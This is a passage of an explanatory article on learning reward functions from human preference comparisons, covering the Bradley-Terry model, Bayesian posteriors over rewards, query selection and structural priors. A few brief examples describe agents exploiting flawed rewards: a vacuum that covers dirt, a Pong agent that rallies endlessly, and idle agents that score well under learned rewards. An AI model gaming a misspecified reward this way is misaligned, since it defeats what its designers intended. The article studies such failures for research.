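# Learning Rewards from Human Preferences: Priors, Query Selection, Exploration and State Augmentation

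## How does an agent learn a reward from human comparisons, and where does it waste them?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. From many such choices, a program infers a reward function, which gives behaviour a numerical score, and the agent learns to score well on it. Researchers first applied the method to small control problems, then to simulated robots and video games. It became widely known through language models, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The basic method needs a great many human answers, which cost money and take time, so much of the later research tries to learn the right reward from fewer answers.

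Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a rule for scoring behavior in advance. At each step the agent observes a *state*, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and takes an *action*, such as applying a torque at each joint. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, now usually a neural network that turns a state into probabilities over actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over all or part of an episode, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

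A designer has to write that reward, and small mistakes in it produce strange behavior. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, and may therefore cover the dirt up. It also describes medical problems in which a patient's death should count as infinitely bad, but the algorithms cannot handle an infinite penalty, so the designer has to invent a finite one. A person who cannot write the right formula can often still say which of two attempts looks better.

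Two groups independently proposed the idea in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Early systems handled problems with a few degrees of freedom and assumed the reward was a weighted sum of features a programmer had picked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hand-picked features with a neural network. Nearly all later work starts from its algorithm.

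### The loop

The 2017 system trains a policy network and a *reward model*, a second network that predicts the reward for a given state and action. Three processes run in parallel and use each other's outputs.

The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the sum of *predicted* rewards. The agent never receives a true reward, even where one exists.

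Meanwhile the program cuts *segments*, or clips, of one to two seconds from the recorded behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. Each pair is a *query*. On the robot tasks, a clip lasted 15 to 60 time steps. The contractors who labelled the pairs had a short description of the task and typically took three to five seconds per pair. They could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program discarded the "can't tell" answers and counted a tie as half a vote for each side. It chose the pairs on which the predictions of three separately trained reward models differed most, but this rule hurt performance on some tasks.

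The third process fits the reward model to all the answers so far. For this the program needs an assumption about how a person's choice depends on reward, and Christiano and colleagues took theirs from a 1952 statistical model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the predicted returns of two clips, that is, the predicted rewards summed over their steps. The Bradley-Terry model then gives

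$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

Only the difference in returns matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model predicts a return of 3 for clip A and 2 for clip B. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$. The training loss, called *cross-entropy*, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ if the person picks A and $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$ if they pick B. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap between the two returns is one minus the probability of the chosen answer. It is 0.27 for the expected answer, A, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for the surprising answer,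 B, which narrows it. An answer that the model already predicts with near certainty hardly changes the gap.

People also make mistakes. The bare formula predicts that they will almost always prefer a clip that is ahead by 10 points of return, so a single mistaken click against it would produce a loss of about 10 and distort the whole model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is a coin toss. This keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95 and limits the loss from any one answer to about 3.

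The first process then uses the improved reward model, which changes the agent's behaviour and produces new clips. Comparisons became less frequent as training went on. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons showed an untrained agent moving at random.

### What the answers leave open

A person comparing clips judges each clip's total reward, but the agent trains on the reward of each step. Suppose that in a three-step clip, a robot arm reaches for a cup, grips it and lifts it. Step rewards of (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both give a return of 3, so comparing the whole clip with others cannot distinguish them. They can still lead to quite different behaviour. Under (3, 0, 0), the agent may do best to reach for the cup repeatedly and never lift it.

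Other clips can help, such as one that begins at the grip. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that unlimited comparisons between clips of every length determine the reward of every transition that can occur, if the person's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The result is strong, but nobody meets its conditions. It uses comparisons between clips of different lengths, even between a single step and no step at all, and it depends on the precise shape of the errors.

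Errors are useful because how often people prefer A to B reveals how much better A is, whereas a person who never errs reveals only the order. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a gamble. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins some amount. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, an errorless judge of single outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so the answers are identical even though the best action differs.

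When all clips have the same length, comparisons cannot determine whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step, however much data is collected. Adding 10 per step, for example, raises the total of every 25-step clip by 250, so the differences between clips and the predicted answers stay the same. Knox and colleagues show that the constant does not affect the best policy if all episodes last equally long, because it raises every possible return by the same amount. If the agent can end an episode early, however, the constant can reverse what the best policy does. In their grid world example, the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy hurries there. Changing the step reward from −1 to +1 makes the best policy avoid the goal forever. In their own experiments of this kind, the standard method failed catastrophically until they added a fix. Christiano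 and colleagues had avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes, though their stated reason was that the moment an episode ends gives away information about the task.

The Bradley-Terry model can also be wrong about how people choose. Knox and colleagues doubt that people add up rewards at all, and found that a measure of how far each clip departs from the best available decisions predicted real choices better than summed reward did. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) raises the concern that some differences are large but hard to see. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. A's merits are hard to notice, so people choose A over B only 60% of the time, and A over C also 60%. B's advantage over C is obvious, so they choose B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but no three scores reproduce these percentages. The Bradley-Terry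 scores that fit them best put B above A, and more answers of the same sort only make this wrong ranking more certain.

### The results of 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant" move to the right. With 700 human answers per task, the results came close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. With 1,400 answers from a *scripted teacher*, a program that answers from the known reward in place of a person, the results were slightly better on average than with the true reward. The researchers attribute this to the learned reward spreading credit over behaviour that usually leads to reward, which gives the agent more guidance along the way. So the freedom to choose between (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) sometimes helps the agent.

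The seven Atari games were harder. Human labellers answered 5,500 queries per game, and the agents learned substantially on most games. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than the standard algorithm trained on the score, because the labellers rewarded any progress towards passing another car. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

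The agent also learned behaviours for which no reward existed. The hopper learned to do backflips in a row from about 900 answers. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that this took under an hour of human time and about 70 hours of simulated experience for the agent. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and thought the resulting flip was less elegant.

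These numbers deserve some caution because each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the answers on two of the robot tasks. The true rewards of the robot tasks were also simple, at most quadratic functions of the robot's measurements, as the paper notes. The experiments did establish that the approach can work with deep networks and with people who know nothing about the algorithm, using feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment.

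Christiano and colleagues thought that reducing the number of labels further would soon stop being worthwhile. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. This comparison holds for tasks that a stranger can judge in four seconds, but not for long answers to medical or legal questions.

### The same scheme for language models

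For a language model, the prompt is the state and the complete response is the action. A person reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The reward model gives prompt $x$ and response $y$ a single score $r(x,y)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$. The episode usually ends after one response, since the response does not determine the next prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022. The developers first train the model on examples of good answers, then fit a reward model to comparisons (InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this), and finally let the model write responses and reinforce those that score well. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

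Some of the ambiguity does not matter in this setting. Both responses in a comparison share a prompt, so adding a number that depends only on the prompt to every score changes no comparison. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) proves that it does not change the best policy either. The method uses this freedom to train the language model directly on the same comparisons, without a separate reward model, using the ratio of the model's new to old probability for a response in place of the reward. But scores can still be compared only where comparisons connect them. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that a dataset that compares texts only within their own domain, such as poems with other poems, gives no basis for comparing scores across domains.

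For mathematics and programming, developers of these models now rely heavily on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the final answer is correct, and Lambert says most current innovation is in this area. Human comparisons are still used for qualities that no program can check, but they are expensive. Lambert recalls that open research groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) still describes data collection as a critical bottleneck.

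### Four defects

After 700 comparisons, many reward functions explain the data about equally well, and the fitting procedure picks one for reasons that have little to do with what the person wants. The remedy is a *prior*, an assumption about which rewards are plausible before the person answers any comparisons. A prior can be a full probability distribution over reward functions or a milder constraint on the reward's form during training. But Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate what people value from what they happen to notice, and a prior over rewards that doesn't model attention doesn't solve this problem.

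The answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information, and many answers carry far less. If the reward model already gives one side a 99% chance of being chosen, and that estimate is correct, the answer carries at most 0.08 bits on average. A question at 50% could carry the full bit, but its answer is worthless if the person is guessing. Xing calculates that the number of answers needed to tell which of two options is better grows with the inverse square of the attention people give to the relevant difference, so a tenth of the attention means a hundred times as many answers. Query selection methods try to find the pairs whose answers will change the reward model most, so they have to distinguish uncertainty in the reward model from guessing by the person.

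The agent shows too narrow a range of behaviour. Every clip comes from what the agent has done, and early in training it does very little. The instructions for the 2017 pendulum task warned labellers to expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen over in both clips. No rule for choosing among such clips can produce a good question. A reward model also doesn't learn about situations that never appear in its data. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Collecting answers throughout training reduces the problem, but the clips still depend on what the current policy does. This is why researchers are interested in *exploration*, which means choosing behaviour for what it may reveal as well as for the reward it should earn. PEBBLE, the 2021 algorithm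 on which most later work with simulated robots builds, has the agent practise varied movements before the first question.

A reward model has to set many weights from few labels. The one for the 2017 robots was tiny by present standards, with two layers of 64 units, but the connections between those two layers alone had 4,096 weights, and it had only 700 answers to train on. A network with so little data can memorise the answers and fail on new clips, so Christiano and colleagues held back about a third of the data for each reward model to check for memorising, and penalised large weights as soon as they found it. Models that work from images have more to memorise, including backgrounds that have nothing to do with the task. Language-model developers reduce the problem by starting the reward model from a network already trained on text. For robots and games, *augmentation* provides more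 training data without more human answers: the program crops a labelled clip, shifts it in time or alters its images, keeps the person's answer, and trains on the copies as well. This works as long as the person would have given the same answer to the altered clip.

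## What does a probability distribution over reward functions add?

The 2017 method produces one reward model, even when quite different reward functions would fit the answers almost as well. Bayesian reward learning keeps track of the alternatives by giving each candidate reward function a prior probability and revising these probabilities after every answer. The revised distribution is the posterior, and its spread shows how much uncertainty about the reward remains.

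### Bayes' rule on one comparison

Suppose the reward of a clip is a weighted sum of two features, speed and smoothness, and only the weights $w$ are unknown. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; P(w)\,\prod_i P(\text{answer}_i \mid w).$$

$P(w)$ is the prior. Each factor in the product is the Bradley-Terry probability that a person with weights $w$ would give that answer. The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to". Dividing the result for each $w$ by the sum of the results for all $w$ gives probabilities.

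Suppose there are three candidate weights: (1, 0) for a person who cares only about speed, (0, 1) for one who cares only about smoothness, and (0.5, 0.5) for one who cares about both. Clip A is fast and jerky, with features (2, 0), and clip B is slow and smooth, with features (0, 1). The person picks A.

With weights (1, 0), the returns are 2 and 0, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$. With (0, 1), the returns are 0 and 1, and the probability is 0.27. With (0.5, 0.5), they are 1 and 0.5, and the probability is 0.62. Multiplying by the prior and rescaling gives the posterior, here for two different priors:

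| Weights (speed, smoothness) | Chance of picking A | Equal prior | Posterior | Unequal prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The prior still matters a lot after one answer, but its influence fades with more answers because it enters the product only once, while every answer adds another factor. The unequal prior makes (1, 0) three times as probable as (0.5, 0.5). Each choice of A over B multiplies that ratio by 0.88/0.62, or about 1.4, so ten such choices multiply it by about 32. The probability of (1, 0) is then 0.97 under the equal prior and 0.99 under the unequal one. A reward function whose prior probability is exactly zero stays at zero after any number of answers.

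The posterior also helps the agent act cautiously. Suppose it can choose between a fast behaviour with features (3, 0) and a balanced one with features (1.5, 1.5). Averaged over the posterior from the equal prior, the fast behaviour earns 2.0 and the balanced one 1.5. But there is a 15% chance that the person cares only about smoothness, in which case the fast behaviour earns nothing. The balanced one earns 1.5 whichever candidate is right. An agent with only the best-fitting reward, (1, 0), would choose the fast behaviour and have no information about this risk.

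A program can use the same probabilities to choose the next query by looking for a pair of clips on which the likely reward functions disagree. The usual score for this is information gain. An agent can also use the probabilities to explore, by drawing a reward function at random from the posterior and acting on it for a while.

A real reward has too many possible weights to list in a table. The methods below differ in which rewards the prior allows and in how they approximate the posterior.

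### From target policies to linear rewards

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) describes an early method that puts the probability distribution over policies and uses no reward function. The method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever clip looks more like what that policy would have done from the same starting state. To score a clip, the program simulates a candidate policy from that state and measures the average distance between the policy's states and actions and those in the clip. The *probit* model, a bell-curve version of the Bradley-Terry formula, converts the difference between the two clips' distances into the probability of each answer. The prior over policy parameters is a bell curve centred on zero, which makes large values unlikely.

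This posterior has no simple formula, so the researchers sampled from it with *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC). The algorithm takes a random walk through parameter space, designed to spend time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. The points it visits are the sample.

The method learned the target policy on all four test problems, which had between 12 and 100 policy parameters. Swinging up a two-link robot took only 25 randomly chosen queries. Driving an underpowered car out of a valley took more than 500 random queries, but only 50 when the queries were selected. The expert was a program that answered exactly as the model assumed, by comparing clips with a hand-designed target policy. Real people may not judge this way. A clip that reaches the goal by an unexpected route is far from the target policy, so the model predicts that the expert will dislike it.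 A policy is also specific to one environment, whereas a reward can be used to train an agent in a new one.

Later work in robotics mostly used a distribution over rewards and kept the rewards linear, as in the example above. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm whose reward depends on the gripper's average distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle. A programmer chooses these features, and a set of samples represents the distribution over their weights. With only three or four unknown weights, a few dozen answers narrow the distribution considerably. In *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019) used the same update to learn which simulated flight paths an expert finds realistic. They chose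 a Bayesian approach because even an expert cannot tell such paths apart perfectly. *CRED* (2026), which also varies the environment in which the robot acts, still learns a vector of linear weights from comparisons.

### Demonstrations as a prior

Many of these systems make little use of the prior. For instance, *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) uses an uninformative prior in its experiments, but notes that the prior could incorporate domain knowledge or demonstrations.

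Bıyık and colleagues did use demonstrations. Before asking any questions, their system has the person show the robot what to do, for example by steering the arm from a keyboard. If the demonstration has total features $\Phi$, the starting belief is

$$P_0(w) \;\propto\; P(w)\, e^{\beta\, w\cdot\Phi},$$

which favours weights that give the demonstration a high return. The number $\beta$ expresses how far to trust the demonstrator. In the speed and smoothness example, a demonstration with features (3, 1) and $\beta = 1$ would turn the equal prior into 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. With $\beta = 0.2$ it would become 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, which is hardly a commitment.

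In simulations with scripted teachers, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave as accurate a reward as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task, and 20 with the robot arm. The demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. This makes sense because a comparison provides at most one bit of information, while a demonstration shows a whole course of action.

Three demonstrations worked better than one in the landing task and, at first, in the driving task. With the robot arm, learning was slower with three than with one, though still faster than with none. Good demonstrations are hard to produce for the arm, and several mediocre ones concentrated the prior in the wrong place. Bıyık and colleagues recommend a single demonstration.

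They also had 15 people train a physical arm in two ways: with five demonstrations alone, and with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The participants judged the robot trained with comparisons significantly better at the task. Many had struggled to steer the arm, and the robots trained only on demonstrations often did not reach for the goal because the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. The comparisons corrected a prior that would have been poor on its own. However, participants did not find the combined system easier to use, and some complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. The study did not test comparisons without a demonstration, so the saving of 10 to 25 queries was shown only in simulation.

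### When a weighted sum is too simple

A linear reward can favour more speed or less speed, but not a moderate speed. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a *Gaussian process*, a prior over whole curves and surfaces. It treats the rewards of any set of behaviours as jointly normal, with a correlation that depends on how similar their features are. Two golf shots at nearly the same speed and angle should earn nearly the same reward, but the learner can infer little about one shot's reward from that of a very different shot. Apart from this smoothness, the reward can have almost any shape. Because comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to all rewards, the paper fixes the reward of one arbitrary behaviour at zero.

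Because the answers follow the probit model, the exact posterior is no longer a Gaussian process. The program therefore uses a *Laplace approximation*, which finds the most probable reward function and fits a bell curve around it. The curve is narrower in directions where the posterior falls off more steeply.

A study with ten people compared the more flexible Gaussian process reward with a linear one. Each participant privately assigned scores to eight targets in a version of mini-golf, and a robot that did not know where the targets were tried to learn the scores from comparisons of its shots. It could vary only the speed and angle of a shot. A linear reward has its maximum at an extreme combination of the two, so it cannot make a target in the middle the best one. After 15 queries, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of the participants' answers to new comparisons, against 62% for the linear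 model. Participants rated its best shot 6.9 out of 9, against 3.4 for the linear model's. The linear model did well only when someone's favourite target was near an edge. The accuracy figures come from just five test questions per person, but the ratings also favour the Gaussian process, by a large margin.

In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the more flexible Gaussian process caught up. A more serious limit is that computation becomes heavy as features are added, and the researchers thought it unrealistic to feed in a raw trajectory, so someone still has to choose a short list of features.

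### Posteriors for rewards learned from images

A game screen has thousands of pixels and no obvious short list of features, so *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to produce one. Its method, *Bayesian REX*, first trains the network on the comparisons and on tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting the next frame or working out which action led from one frame to the next. The network learns to summarise each frame in 64 numbers. Bayesian REX then freezes the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum of these numbers, so only the 64 weights of the last layer are uncertain.

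This makes sampling fast. The network processes each clip once, and testing a new set of weights then takes only a few multiplications. With 66 comparisons, a laptop drew 100,000 samples from the posterior in about five minutes. Older Bayesian methods that learn from demonstrations have to train an agent for every candidate reward, which for these games would take more than ten hours per sample.

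Agents trained on the average reward beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested, and in three of them also beat an earlier method that fits a single reward. The posterior thus improved performance modestly, but it was more useful for judging agents. Brown and colleagues computed each agent's return under every sampled reward and took the 5th percentile as a cautious estimate. They included an agent that never presses a button, because doing nothing can keep a game running for a very long time, and a learned reward function often gives a small reward for each moment of survival.

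| Game and agent | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Seaquest, partly trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest, idle | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the average was too high for the idle agent, but the cautious estimate was not. In Seaquest, both were too high because nearly every sampled reward function gave the idle agent a high return. In Breakout, the cautious estimate was higher for an agent that had never released the ball than for one that played far better than any demonstration. The better agent reached layers of bricks that the demonstrations had never touched, and the posterior was uncertain about them. A low cautious estimate can therefore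 mean that a behaviour is bad or merely that it is new.

More data fixed both failures. One extra ranked example of idling in Seaquest lowered the idle agent's average to −322, and two extra examples in Breakout put the agents in the right order. The rankings came from the game score, so these experiments don't show whether people would supply them as reliably.

### Posteriors for whole networks

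Bayesian REX models uncertainty only in the network's last layer. Several methods try to capture uncertainty in the other layers too, and the most popular is the *ensemble*, which trains several networks from different random starting points and treats them as samples from the posterior. The networks should agree where the data determine the reward, and may disagree elsewhere. *Dropout* takes less compute because it trains only one network. It switches off a random part of that network at each training step and again when making predictions, so that each random pattern acts as a different network. The Laplace approximation also works for networks, by fitting a bell curve around the trained weights.

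None of these is reliably a true posterior. Brown and colleagues tried the first two on their games. Dropout gave the idle agents in Breakout and Seaquest far higher cautious estimates than it gave any agent that played. An ensemble of five correctly rated idling in Seaquest as worthless, which Bayesian REX had not done, but it also ranked the three better Seaquest players below the worst one.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) proposes *PreferenceEKF*, which keeps a bell-curve posterior over a small set of directions in which the whole network can change. This restriction saves memory, because a bell curve over $n$ weights needs an $n \times n$ table of variances and covariances. The networks in the main experiments are as small as the reward model for the 2017 robots, but the 4,096 weights between the two layers alone would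 need a table of nearly 17 million entries. A table for 200 directions has 40,000.

To find the directions, the program trains the network briefly on eight labelled pairs and saves 200 snapshots of its weights. Singular value decomposition then extracts the directions in which the weights varied most. The weights of every allowed network have the form $\theta = Az + \theta_*$, where $\theta_*$ is the last snapshot, the columns of $A$ are the directions, and $z$ is a list of 200 numbers that set how far to move along each. Random directions work about as well if there are enough of them, and they require no labelled pairs at the start.

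The program updates its belief about $z$ with an *extended Kalman filter*. Engineers use Kalman filters to track moving objects: the filter predicts the next measurement, compares it with the real one, and corrects its estimate by an amount that depends on how uncertain the estimate and the measurement are. Here the hidden quantity is $z$ and the measurement is the person's answer, $y = 1$ for A and $y = 0$ for B. The prediction $\hat p$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of A. Since this probability is a curved function of $z$, the "extended" filter replaces the curve by its tangent, with slope $H$. In one dimension, with mean $\mu$, variance $\Sigma$ and measurement noise $V$, the update is

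$$K = \frac{\Sigma H}{H^2\Sigma + V}, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + K(y-\hat p), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{new}} = (1-KH)\,\Sigma.$$

Suppose clip A's return exceeds B's by $2z$, the mean of $z$ is 0, and both $\Sigma$ and $V$ are 0.07, the values Zhou and Biyik chose. Then $\hat p = 0.5$, the slope is 0.5 and $K$ is 0.4. If the person picks A, the mean rises to 0.2, the variance falls to 0.056, and the predicted probability that the person would pick A in the same comparison rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The filter can then discard the answer because later updates use only the new mean and variance, whereas the competing methods reprocess all previous answers at each update.

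The tangent is nearly flat where the prediction is confident. If the filter had given A a 99% chance and the person picked B, the mean would move by only 0.02, whereas ordinary training makes its largest updates on surprising answers. PreferenceEKF is therefore well protected against a mistaken click, but slow to correct a confident prediction that is wrong.

Zhou and Biyik compared it with an ensemble, dropout, the Laplace approximation and MCMC on the last layer, which is close to Bayesian REX. They tested the methods on 12 simulated tasks, including mazes, walking robots and a hand twirling a pen, with 60 queries each and a scripted teacher that made some mistakes.

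PreferenceEKF made better use of the same labels than the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods, as its predictions of new answers improved significantly faster. It did not differ significantly from last-layer MCMC ($p = 0.064$). Choosing queries by information gain helped it little compared with choosing them at random ($p = 0.077$). Part of its lead over the ensemble may come from the ensemble's small size. With five networks, the ensemble reached a log-likelihood of −0.52 on new comparisons, against −0.22 for PreferenceEKF with five samples (closer to zero is better). With 100 of each, the figures were −0.31 and −0.26.

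PreferenceEKF's advantage in running time is clearer. A run took about 12 minutes with PreferenceEKF, 355 with the Laplace approximation and 780 with last-layer MCMC, and the ensemble took about five times as long as PreferenceEKF. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, answers it gives a 70% chance occur 70% of the time. PreferenceEKF had the smallest average calibration error and came second to the ensemble on the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. These comparisons used only one task and three runs, so the evidence is limited.

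Better reward models did not lead to better behaviour. Zhou and Biyik trained agents on the rewards from each of the five methods, and the agents performed about equally well. They did as well as agents trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models as large as language models. For those, researchers have turned to *epistemic neural networks*, a different way of representing a network's uncertainty.

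### When the prior or the model of the human is wrong

If the assumptions behind a posterior are wrong, more data can concentrate it on a wrong answer. Suppose the person's real weights are (0.5, 0.5), but the designer left that option out of the three candidates. The person compares A and B 100 times and, as the formula predicts, picks A 62 times. Of the two remaining candidates, (1, 0) fits slightly better, because it predicts 88 choices of A and (0, 1) predicts only 27. Over 100 answers, this slight advantage adds up to a posterior probability of 99% for (1, 0). That probability doesn't show that both candidates fit badly. To detect the poor fit, a program would have to compare the predicted 88% with the observed 62%. The linear model in the mini-golf study had the same defect, since no weights could describe a person who liked a target in the middle.

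The result also depends on how much human error the learner assumes. Researchers often multiply the difference in returns in the Bradley-Terry formula by a factor $\beta$, which is larger for a more careful judge. If the learner in the first example had assumed $\beta = 5$ instead of 1, the single answer would have cut the probability of (0, 1) from 0.33 to 0.003. That is too confident if the right value is 1, because someone who cares only about smoothness would then give that answer 27% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$ the probability would fall only to 0.29, and the learner would need many more answers than necessary.

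Zhou and Biyik saw both problems. When they set the initial uncertainty high and the measurement noise low, predictions improved for a few queries and then steadily got worse. With low initial uncertainty and high measurement noise, the model barely learned. They tuned these values in experiments with known rewards, which is harder to do with a real person whose reward is unknown.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much a wrong model of the human can distort rewards inferred from demonstrations. They prove that a tiny error in the model can produce an enormous error in the reward, but the proof relies on a person whose behaviour deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset. They also prove that if the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters,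 roughly a hill with a single peak, the expected squared error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Their experiments with simulated biases and real demonstrations agreed with this. For a linear reward, the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is also concave, which gives some reason to hope for similar stability with comparisons. However, the theorem does not cover comparisons, and a neural reward model generally lacks this single-peaked shape.

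*Human irrationality* (2021), however, found that wrongly assuming the standard model of noisy but rational choice harmed learning far more than the irrationality itself. It compared learners that assume this model with learners that know how a person deviates from rational choice. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond the few steps they plan ahead. A learner using the standard model infers that the distant reward cannot be much better.

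Learners can also be wrong about the options a person weighed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they could not properly assess the cheaper one. A robot then infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the learner updates towards the opposite of the true reward. Asking a person to compare two clips avoids much of this problem because the options are known, but the person's answer does not show which differences they noticed.

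Most of these methods also assume that all the answers come from one person, or from people who want the same thing. When Zhou and Biyik replaced the scripted teacher with a crowd of real people, none of the five methods predicted the crowd's answers well. The researchers suspect that the people had different preferences. If so, the crowd has several reward functions, and a single bell curve around one of them cannot represent them all.

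## Can assumptions about how rewards are structured replace some human labels?

Few researchers who use neural reward models compute a posterior. Most build in an assumption more cheaply, by adding a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the person's answers. The second, called a *structural prior*, is small when the rewards have the form the designer expects, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Reward functions that fit the answers equally well have the same first term, so the second determines which one is chosen. For the robot arm and the cup, step rewards of (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) give the same return, and a prior that penalises uneven rewards would select (1, 1, 1).

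Some structural priors follow directly from Bayes' rule as extra terms in the loss, because taking logarithms turns the product of prior and likelihood into a sum. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) derives this term for a designer who starts with a rough guess $r_0$ at the reward. If the prior is a bell curve around $r_0$ with variance $\sigma^2$, the term is $(r-r_0)^2/2\sigma^2$. Minimising the loss finds the peak of the posterior but not its width, so it gives a single reward function, without a measure of how plausible the alternatives are or the cautious estimates that Bayesian REX provides. However, it lets the designer use assumptions that would be hard to write as a probability distribution.

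### One label for a whole clip

Many structural priors concern *credit assignment*, the question of which moments in a clip led the person to prefer it. The person's label applies to the whole clip, so it doesn't identify those moments. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how a standard reward model assigns reward to individual steps in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. In a task where the arm unplugs a peg, more than 40% of steps had a true reward below 0.05 and only a few had a high one, but the learned model gave most steps a middling reward of 0.4 to 0.5. In a task where the arm closes a box, the learned reward was almost flat within each clip.

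This happens because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If the model assigns 0.1 more reward to each step of a preferred 50-step clip, that clip's total is higher by 5, and its predicted chance of being chosen is 99%. The loss is then close to zero, so further training changes the model little, even though it has not learned which step mattered.

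### PRIOR

*Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) proposes PRIOR, a method that adds two terms to the loss.

The *reconstruction prior* uses a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the last state of a clip from the earlier ones. The transformer combines the earlier states using *attention weights* that add up to 1, and PRIOR takes each state's weight as its importance. Verma and Metcalf define important states as those the agent visits often, and expect attention to reflect this. A softmax function turns the predicted rewards for the clip's steps into positive shares that also add up to 1, and the loss measures the mismatch between shares and weights. For example, if the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, predicted rewards of −0.95, −0.25 and 1.00 give shares that match them almost exactly.

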